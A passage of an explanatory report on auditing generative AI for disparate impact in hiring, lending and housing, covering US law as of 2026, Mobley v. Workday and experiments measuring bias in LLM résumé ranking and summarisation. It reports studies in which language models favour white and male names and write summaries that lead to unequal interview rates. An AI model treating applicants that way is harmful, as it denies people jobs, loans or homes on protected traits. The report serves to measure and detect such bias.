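# Disparate-impact audits of open-ended generative models in hiring, lending and housing

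## What a disparate-impact audit measures, and how generative models differ from classifiers

A disparate-impact audit checks whether a practice that looks neutral gives a favourable result to members of one protected group less often than to members of another. A protected group is one defined by a trait that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex or national origin, and the favourable result might be a job interview, a mortgage or a tenancy. The method developed in the United States around written employment tests. It is fairly easy to apply to classifiers, which are machine-learning systems that give each case a score or a label, such as "approve" or "decline". Generative models, which produce text or images in response to a prompt, are harder to audit this way. An employer, lender or landlord can use one to score applicants as a classifier would, but people also use these models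 to summarise applications, get advice and invent characters who are not real applicants.

### Treatment, impact and the three legal steps

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer throws away women's applications. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, if an employer makes every applicant for a warehouse job lift 40 kilograms, the test will probably rule out more women than men, and the employer may have to show that the job requires it.

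The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in its 1971 decision *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (FindLaw, 2024). At its Dan River power station in North Carolina, Duke Power had openly kept Black employees in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect, the company began requiring new hires in those other departments to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well as a high-school diploma. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the appeals court let the requirements stand for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" and that an employer who uses such a practice must show that it relates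 to job performance. Duke Power could not show this, as it had adopted the requirements without any serious study, and employees who had never met them continued to perform well and win promotions.

The statistics in the opinion came from outside Duke Power. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, federal officials had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two. An auditor today would start by counting the company's own applicants, which nobody did then.

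Congress wrote a fuller procedure into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's lawyers lay it out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity.

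The Supreme Court extended disparate-impact claims to housing in 2015, and lending has its own discrimination statute. The Justice Department's lawyers want a much narrower reading of the three steps, but Title VII itself has not changed, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) pointed out in July.

An attempt to remove a disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better than others and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by doing so, because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An organisation that finds a gap therefore takes less legal risk by looking for a different practice to apply to everyone than by adjusting the results group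 by group.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable result. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies set the usual benchmark in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80, such as the women's 0.70, as evidence of adverse impact.

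That is only a reason to look further. It bears on just the first legal step, and the employer may have a good justification. The applicant pool may also be unusual. The Guidelines give the example of a special recruiting drive that brings in minority or female candidates who are not typical of the employer's usual applicants. The gap may also be due to chance, which is why a significance test accompanies the ratio.

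The test asks how often a gap this large would turn up if both groups really had the same chance. In the example the employer selected 102 of 200 people, or 51%. With a common rate of 51%, the difference between two groups of 100 would vary by chance with a standard error of

√(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071.

The difference of 0.18 is about 2.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance roughly once in ninety tries. If the numbers were halved, to 30 of 50 men and 21 of 50 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would be only 1.8 standard errors, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about once in fourteen tries. Many statisticians would call that inconclusive. With large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio is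 0.95, which is close to parity, yet the difference exceeds four standard errors and is almost certainly not due to chance.

Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Practical significance matters in audits of software because running a model enough times can make almost any difference statistically significant.

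### What the calculation takes for granted

A selection rate, such as 42 out of 100, can be calculated only for a defined pool of applicants. The Supreme Court accepted census figures in *Griggs*, but it required more in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* in 1989. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts the case, nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that they filled most of the cannery jobs while white workers filled most of the others. The Court ruled that such percentages were not enough by themselves and that the workers had to identify the specific hiring practice that produced them.

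The calculation also needs a favourable result to count, and counting the unfavourable one instead can change the answer. If a landlord accepts 98% of one group and 96% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98, but the landlord rejects the second group twice as often. The Guidelines cover selection procedures that an employer uses as a basis for decisions such as hiring, promotion or referral. They do not cover recruitment, which determines who applies.

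Disparate-impact analysis also requires a decision-maker. The second and third legal steps concern whether an employer can show business necessity and whether it refused a less discriminatory alternative. Both make little sense unless a person or organisation chose the practice and could have chosen another.

Finally, the auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records showing how their procedures affect applicants by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has kept no such records and a group is underrepresented in the job, enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

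A disparate-impact audit suits a credit model that approves or declines each applicant, provided the bank knows which groups its applicants belong to. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that a classifier's output often translates directly into an allocative decision, one that hands out jobs, loans or homes, while generated text often does not. They also warn that generated text is a less stable object of study. It changes with the course of a conversation and with sampling settings, which control how random the word choice is and which users can often alter after the developer has finished testing.

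The older method can still be applied to generative models, but how difficult this is depends on the model's task. For example, Zollo and colleagues see no obstacle to applying existing disparate-impact law when a company uses a language model to read résumés and pick the people to interview.

### Four uses of a generative model

The same model can do all four of the jobs below, sometimes for the same customer on the same day.

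| Use | Defined pool? | Favourable result? | Decision-maker? | Known group membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It decides or scores | Yes | Yes, once someone sets a cutoff | Yes, the organisation using it | If the organisation collects it |
| It writes something a human decision-maker reads | Yes | Only in the reader's later decision | Yes, the reader and their organisation | If the organisation collects it |
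| It advises the person affected | Seldom | Often unclear | Mainly the person advised | Seldom |
| It invents people | No | No | Not at this stage | Only as the output depicts it |

**Deciding or scoring** is the task most like a classifier's. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated an employer who ranks résumés by how well they match a job description. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions across nine occupations and gave the résumés names associated with Black or white men or women. They then used three language models that convert text into lists of numbers to measure how similar each résumé was to each job description. Because a similarity score doesn't select anyone, they counted the top 10% of résumés for each job as selected. They could then compare selection rates using a chi-square test, which checks whether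 the mix of groups among those selected differs from what chance would produce. Men's names were favored in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no difference in the rest. White-associated names were favored in 85.1% of the race tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. The design also measures something closer to disparate treatment than disparate impact, because the résumés were identical apart from the name and any gap had to come from the models' response to it. Real applicants also differ in their schools, job histories and career breaks, and a model that never saw a name could still produce a disparate impact through those differences. Scoring also lets an auditor compare the model's errors across groups, as well as its selections, if the organisation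 later learns who repaid the loan or did the job well.

**When a model writes for a human decision-maker**, there is still a pool of applicants to compare, but the model's output no longer contains the favourable result. A résumé summary, for example, neither accepts nor rejects the applicant. Zollo and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 250 résumés for a social-work job and made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarised them. The researchers first graded the summaries with ROUGE, a standard score for how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the new one. Each model's average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other, and Llama-2-7B had the best average overall. A company that checked no further would probably have chosen Llama-2-7B and reported that it was fair.

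Next the researchers gave the summaries to another language model, which selected candidates to interview in the role of a hiring manager. It selected white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates when it used Llama-2-7B's summaries. The largest gap between groups was under 2% when it used Gemma-2-2B's. The researchers then had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The bias fell sharply, so most of it had come from the summaries and not from the second model's response to names.

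A pair of summaries by a third model illustrates the mechanism. From the same résumé, the model wrote a 1,009-character summary for "John Harris" that praised his "excellent interpersonal and communication skills", and a 733-character summary for "Diego Hernandez" that mentioned "strong interpersonal skills". Harris got the interview, even though the Hernandez summary had the higher ROUGE score.

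A simulated manager is weak evidence about real ones, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But the experiment does show that selection can be unequal even when text quality is equal, so an auditor who examines only the text may miss the disparity. It also illustrates the third legal step, the search for a less discriminatory alternative. When the researchers compared summaries on tone, length and words that suggest reliability or emotional intelligence, Gemma-2-2B looked better than Llama-2-7B, and a company could have adopted it as such an alternative at little cost.

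Some models **advise the person affected** rather than the employer, lender or landlord. Someone asks a chatbot what salary to request, whether to apply for a mortgage, or which neighbourhoods to consider. If the answers steer women towards lower salaries or Black house-hunters towards fewer areas, the harm could be considerable, but no institution has rejected anyone, and the people affected may never appear in an applicant pool. Under the closest provision in the Guidelines, a gap too small to fail the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if the employer's own actions have discouraged one group from applying. That could apply to an employer's chatbot, but it does not obviously cover a general-purpose assistant, whose maker often does not know the user's race and has no vacancy to fill.

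A favourable result is hard to define here too. A candidate advised to ask for a higher salary may get it or may lose the offer. Advice also tends to come over several turns, which complicates testing. In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues put hostile questions about protected groups to several models, first in isolation and then in the middle of a simulated conversation about schoolwork or health. Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than Gemma-2-2B on the isolated questions but more discriminatory within a conversation. The questions were meant to provoke offensive replies rather than bad financial advice, but the reversal is a reason to distrust a single-question test of a model that people will talk to at length.

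**Inventing people** meets none of the conditions in full. A user asks for a picture of a lawyer, a story about a landlord or ten sample customers for a marketing plan, and the model generates people with names, faces and occupations. Studies that Zollo and colleagues cite found that image generators depicted far fewer women when asked for doctors or lawyers. An auditor can count the women in such a set, but the model had no applicants to turn away, so the count gives a share rather than a selection rate. The cannery workers in *Wards Cove* also relied on a bare percentage, but theirs had a hiring process behind it. To call the share too low, the auditor has to choose a comparison distribution, the demographic shares the invented people are judged against, and disparate-impact law does not supply one.

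Text that a model invents can still influence a real decision. An employer might ask a model to describe the ideal candidate and then rank applicants by how closely they match that description. Because the applicants are real people competing for a job, the auditor can again count who is selected.

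## Which laws apply and who must answer for the result

In the United States, separate statutes cover employment, housing and lending, and some support disparate-impact claims more firmly than others. Since April 2025, federal agencies have stopped enforcing much of this law, but Congress has not changed the statutes. An auditor therefore has to consider both which claims a regulator will pursue and which ones a rejected applicant can still take to court.

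### The four federal statutes

Title VII is the firmest legal basis for disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote the three legal steps into it in 1991. Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Age falls under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that act in *Smith v. City of Jackson* in 2005, but employers have an easier defence because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

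The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, including mortgages. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The majority warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions, and required plaintiffs to show that the policy they challenge caused the gap.

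The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending in general, offers the weakest support for disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows them. For decades lenders followed Regulation B, the detailed rules under the act, which from 1977 referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. When the Federal Reserve wrote that passage, it relied on the act's legislative history, not its text.

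### How the federal agencies withdrew

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In a passage the Justice Department later quoted, the president objected that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination when groups have different outcomes. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the doctrine from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

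**Credit.** On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. The bureau had received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law.

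The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. If a lender's chatbot gave some groups less encouraging answers without stating a preference, that would probably not count as discouragement under the new rule.

Two advocacy groups and two companies that test credit models for discrimination sued the bureau on May 27. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it still applies to lenders. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well rule for the bureau.

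**Jobs.** On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. Its lawyers did not reject disparate-impact claims altogether, but they read each of the three legal steps in the employer's favour:

- The person complaining must show, from the first court filing onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity.
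- The employer need show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Tests and background checks count as job related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
- The person complaining must prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

Under this reading, an employer who used a language model to rank résumés against a job description would almost always have a defence, because such a ranking has some plausible connection to the job. The applicant would then have to find a better model or prompt. This can be easier than designing an improved written exam, because anyone with the résumés can run them through a second model. But a rejected applicant normally lacks the other candidates' résumés and the employer's prompt, and so may be unable to show even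 that a disparity exists.

The lawyers left age claims out of their opinion, reasoning that the Constitution does not subject age classifications to the same scrutiny as racial ones. Commentators disagree about which other agencies must follow the opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. The opinion does not bind courts under either view.

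The EEOC also plans to rescind the parts of the Uniform Guidelines that explain how an employer can justify a selection procedure with an adverse impact. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the plan had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. Other agencies could keep using the Guidelines. Under Title VII, the EEOC can issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so rescinding these parts would withdraw its advice without changing what the statute prohibits.

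**Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) now prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination and has revoked earlier guidance, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rule. No final rule appears to have followed. If HUD removes the rule, courts would have to work out the test themselves, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, but they would still have to follow the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

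| Decision | Statute | Federal position, December 2026 | Can applicants still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job (race, color, religion, sex, national origin) | Title VII | EEOC has dropped the theory | Yes |
| Job (age) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | June 2026 opinion leaves these claims aside | Yes |
| Home or mortgage | Fair Housing Act | HUD gives priority to intentional discrimination | Yes |
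| Other loan or credit card | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB denies that the theory applies | Yes, but a court may reject the theory |

A mortgage lender therefore still faces federal disparate-impact claims, while a credit-card issuer or car-loan company may not. State law can fill some of the gap. The CFPB's rule does not change state discrimination laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which specifically mentions New Jersey. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general promised in new guidance to keep enforcing civil rights protections in employment, lending and housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

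Private lawsuits can't fully replace federal investigations because applicants get evidence later than agencies do. An agency can demand an employer's records before it decides whether to sue. An applicant often knows only that they were rejected, and must persuade a judge that the case is plausible before seeing any data.

### The case for the retreat and the case against it

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument for the retreat is that almost any job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer who fears liability for unequal results has a reason to manage those results by race. The Office cites New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam. It also objects to the cost of defending a test under the Guidelines, which list 34 essential items of documentation just for validation studies that check whether scores predict job performance.

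The lawyers' constitutional argument draws on the Supreme Court's warnings in the 2015 housing case and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which limited one section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. They want the same limit for Title VII, so that unequal results would serve only as evidence of likely intent.

A group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, replied on July 1. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that this wording does not require a motive. They criticise the Justice Department for relying on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and for borrowing from *Callais*, which concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing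 voting districts. They also say the department has no evidence that disparate-impact law pushes employers into race-based decisions.

The former officials have the stronger textual argument on Title VII. Congress required a challenged practice to be "consistent with business necessity", and "necessity" is hard to read as "convenient". *Griggs* is also awkward for the Justice Department, because the lower courts in that case had found no intent to discriminate. The department's lawyers answer that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is a fair point given Duke Power's history, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on that risk.

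The CFPB has a stronger textual case. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the bureau's argument that the credit act lacks the effects language the Supreme Court found in other statutes. The National Consumer Law Center counters that the bureau is discarding 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. That history may carry less weight now, because since 2024 courts have interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

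The former officials call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated hiring systems create unjustified barriers. An employer who buys a ranking model seldom intends it to disadvantage women or older applicants, so a legal test for likely intent would miss many of the disparities an audit can find.

The Justice Department's position also makes it harder for employers to act on an audit. Its lawyers regard even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, that might cover an employer who switches résumé-summarising models because the new one produces a smaller racial gap. Yet the lawyers also accept that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. They do not explain how an employer could safely adopt such an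 alternative because it has less disparate impact.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on automated hiring began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Mobley claimed that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday had not advertised the jobs he applied for and would not have employed him.

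Federal employment law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and Mobley's case against Workday depends on that. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. According to the complaint, employers had handed a traditional part of hiring to Workday's software, which rejected some applicants and recommended others. The judge contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the selection. She was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient to proceed, so Mobley still has to prove that the software did what he says.

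On May 16, 2025, the judge preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action, in which people with similar claims receive a notice and choose whether to join. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). These included claims under California law, which survived because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. A vendor's home state may therefore matter as well as the applicant's.

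Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two papers that Workday filed on November 10, 2026. In one, the company opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age collective, which would leave the 15,000 people in it to sue individually. Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on both for March 9, 2027.

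Workday argues that the plaintiffs have not identified a single practice that affected them all. They challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and Workday says that recruiters, not the software, decide whom to reject. If Workday is right, a court would have to decide separately for each job whether it acted as an agent.

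Workday also says there is no evidence that its features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined the age collective. The plaintiffs' evidence has a serious gap. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others handed over did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

The company also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about not getting hired will mostly report rejection or silence whatever the software did. A better test would compare selection rates by age among all applicants, with the features on and off. Neither filing gives the number of applicants the software rejected, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against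 anyone.

The federal retreat has so far had little effect on the age claims, because private plaintiffs brought them and the Justice Department's June opinion does not address them. The proposed race and sex classes are at greater risk, since Workday could urge the court to adopt the department's reading of Title VII.

### When a developer, a vendor and an employer all contribute

Suppose an employer tells a hiring product to favour "steady career progression". The vendor's software adds its own instructions, sends the résumés to another company's general-purpose language model and turns the replies into scores. Women who took time off to raise children get lower scores, and each of the three companies could plausibly blame the other two.

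The employer is the easiest party to hold responsible. It chose the practice and made the hiring decision, and Title VII does not excuse a selection procedure just because someone else built it. Connecticut's SB 5 has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

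The vendor's legal exposure depends on how much of the hiring process the employer has handed over. Under the theory in *Mobley*, a vendor is more exposed if its product automatically rejects low-scoring applicants than if it summarises each résumé for a recruiter. Many products fall between the two. A recruiter with 2,000 applications may never look beyond the fifty with the highest scores, even though the software has formally rejected nobody.

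*Mobley* does not settle whether the developer of a general-purpose model is liable. The agency theory fits such a developer less well, because it may not know that anyone is using its model for hiring, and no employer has asked it to screen applicants. Its role looks more like that of a company that makes spreadsheet software. A developer that sells its own screening product would be in much the same position as Workday.

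An applicant may not have to divide the blame among the three. Title VII requires applicants to identify a particular practice, but it makes an exception for parts of a decision-making process that are "not capable of separation for analysis", which a court can treat as one practice. Software, however, is often easy to separate. An auditor can replace the employer's prompt with a neutral one, changing nothing else, then restore the prompt and change the model. If the gap disappears with the neutral prompt, the employer can fix it. If it persists across prompts but disappears with another model, the vendor is probably better placed to act. Sometimes the gap will appear only with one combination of prompt and model. An employer could cite such tests to argue that the exception does not apply, even though the applicant has no access to the system and cannot run them.

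State liability rules do not fully settle the matter either. Connecticut's provision, as Mills describes it, removes an excuse for employers but does not divide responsibility among the software's suppliers. In California, vendors can also be directly liable under the state's employment discrimination law if they act as an employer's agent and have at least five employees, following the state Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*. Someone must still show that the vendor acted as an agent. Some states and cities also require audits or impact assessments, but a duty to test a system is separate from liability for its results. Contracts between the companies may determine who ultimately pays, but they do not normally take away an applicant's right to sue. Whoever the defendant is, working out what caused a disparity requires a record of the prompt, product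 settings and model version behind each score.

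## Deciding what counts as a selection when the output is text

To calculate a selection rate from generated text about applicants, an auditor has to follow the text to the point where someone gains or loses a job, a loan or a tenancy, and count those outcomes. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) recommends settling three matters before measuring anything: the benefit or harm at stake, the traits that should make no difference to it, and the factors that may justify a difference. For a résumé screen, these might be an interview, the applicant's race or sex, and relevant experience. Under the paper's definition, the screen is fair if equally experienced applicants have the same prospects whatever their group. A disparate-impact audit starts by comparing all applicants without adjusting for experience, and leaves it to the employer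 to show that experience explains the gap and matters for the job.

The benefit, the pool and the necessary records depend on what the model produces:

| Output | Favourable result | Pool | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | A "yes" that moves the applicant to the next stage | Everyone whose application went to the model | The full reply and what the software did with it |
| Score with a cut-off | A score at or above the cut-off | Everyone scored for the vacancy | Every score, the cut-off and any change to it |
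| Ranking with a shortlist | A place on the shortlist | Everyone ranked for the vacancy | The full order and which applications the recruiter opened |
| Summary for a recruiter | An invitation to interview | Everyone whose résumé the model summarised | The summary, whether the recruiter opened the résumé, and the decision |
| Advice to the applicant | What the advice helps the person obtain, such as higher pay | People who asked the same kind of question | The conversation, what the system knew about the user and, if possible, what the user did next |

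### Yes-or-no answers and scores

Even when asked for a yes or no, a language model may refuse to answer or reply that a candidate is "potentially suitable". Suppose a model assesses 100 men and 100 women. It answers yes for 50 men and 45 women, no for 45 men and 35 women, and gives an unclear reply for the other 5 men and 20 women. An auditor who discards the unclear replies will calculate selection rates of 53% for men and 56% for women. But if the employer's software rejects everyone without a clear yes, the actual rates are 50% for men and 45% for women. The auditor therefore needs the raw replies and the rule the software applied to them.

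When a model scores applicants, the choice of cut-off can change which group has the higher selection rate. For example, if five men score 9, 9, 4, 4 and 4, and five women all score 6, both groups average 6. An employer using a cut-off of 7 would interview two men and no women, but lowering the cut-off to 5 would add all five women and no more men.

Audits that compare average scores can therefore miss gaps in selection rates. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten language models judge how well candidates suited four jobs. Each pool held eight candidates, a man and a woman from each of four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers simulated many rounds of hiring in which only the highest-scoring candidates were selected, and checked which measures of bias predicted the gaps in selection rates between groups. The difference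 in average scores, a common measure in earlier audits, had a correlation of only 0.13 with those gaps. A measure based on how often a member of one group outranks a member of another reached 0.86. The difference in average scores correlated much more strongly (0.89) when the models graded essays, probably because those scores had fewer extreme values.

The rank-based measure can still mislead. In the example above, a randomly chosen woman outranks a randomly chosen man 60% of the time, yet with a cut-off of 7 only men get interviews. An auditor who knows the cut-off should count the people above it. If the employer has not chosen one yet, the auditor can report selection rates at several plausible cut-offs.

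### Rankings and shortlists

With a ranked list, the cut-off is often wherever the recruiter stops reading. The employer may never have written it down, so the auditor has to recover it from records of what recruiters did. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, keeps such records. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that its recruiters view an average of 106 CVs for each job, click on 24 and contact 23. An auditor could treat any of these steps as the favourable result. Contact is the step closest to being hired, although Jobindex does not learn whether the employer hired the person.

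The choice of pool can also change the finding. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four models to rank résumés with names typical of Black or white men or women, then tested whether the four groups appeared equally often among the top résumés. On average across the models, the mix was significantly uneven for about 4% of individual job postings, but for 31% of occupations when the researchers pooled the postings within each occupation. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples. An employer that reports each vacancy separately could therefore find almost nothing wrong, so an audit should give the size of each gap as well as the number of significant gaps.

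Seshadri and colleagues also took the top five résumés for each job and changed the names to suggest another race or sex. About 46% of those résumés dropped out of the top five, but swapping a name for another from the same group had a very similar effect. One model dropped 73% of its top five when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces. A ranking that changes this easily is arbitrary, which is a good reason not to use it, but it disadvantages a group only if name changes in one direction remove more résumés than changes in the other. This happened in the same model, where replacing men's names with women's removed 63% of the top five, while the reverse change removed 28%.

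### Summaries that a recruiter reads

A summary contains no cut-off, so the auditor has to have a reader decide who is selected. Zollo and colleagues used a second language model as the reader. In that experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote the best summaries by the usual measure of text quality, but its summaries also led to unequal interview rates.

For each of the 250 fictional social workers, the researchers drew traits such as age, education and hobbies at random. They left out race and ethnicity, so only the name and email address they added later indicated a group. The five summarising models had between two and seven billion parameters and wrote two or three sentences per résumé. The ROUGE scores measured overlap with summaries by a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, and differed between groups by no more than 0.02 for any model.

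Llama-3-70B then played the hiring manager, scoring each candidate from 1 to 10 from the summary. The researchers counted a score of 9 or 10 as an interview, which let them calculate a selection rate for each group of 250 résumés. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, the interview rates of the best-off and worst-off groups differed by 5.2 percentage points. When the researchers withheld the names until after the summary, the gap was 2 points (38.4% against 36.4%). An employer could easily do the same by removing names before the summary and restoring them later, although clubs, schools and volunteer work can also indicate a person's race.

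A gap of 5.2 points would probably pass the four-fifths rule. If the best-off group's interview rate was about 38%, the impact ratio was about 0.86. With the same gap, the ratio would fall below 0.80 only if the best-off group's rate was under 26%. Chance may also explain part of the gap. For two independent samples of 250 with rates near 38%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, and comparing the best and worst of four groups makes a wide gap more likely. Using the same résumés for every group removes some of this noise. To find out how much, an auditor would count the résumés that got an interview under one name but not under another.

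The experiment is better evidence that the method works than that any current product discriminates. The résumés were synthetic, the summarising models are now several generations old, and no human read the résumés or summaries. Llama-3-70B both wrote the reference summaries for the quality test and made the interview decisions. A different model making those decisions, or a cut-off of 8, might have produced a different result.

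Seshadri and colleagues also tested larger summarising models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, on features of the text such as length, reading ease and positive tone. Changing the name to suggest another sex made almost no difference. Changing it to suggest another race made a significant difference in about 17% of tests for the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B. Larger models showed some signs of doing better.

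To check that readers care about wording, the researchers asked six human-resources professionals to choose between two summaries of the same candidate, for 200 pairs in all. Four of the six preferred summaries that quantified the candidate's achievements, and one preferred summaries without numbers. The automated measures also detected differences between the paired summaries. But the researchers had deliberately varied the content of these pairs, for example by including or omitting figures, so the study does not establish how much the subtler differences associated with race would change a recruiter's decision.

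### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

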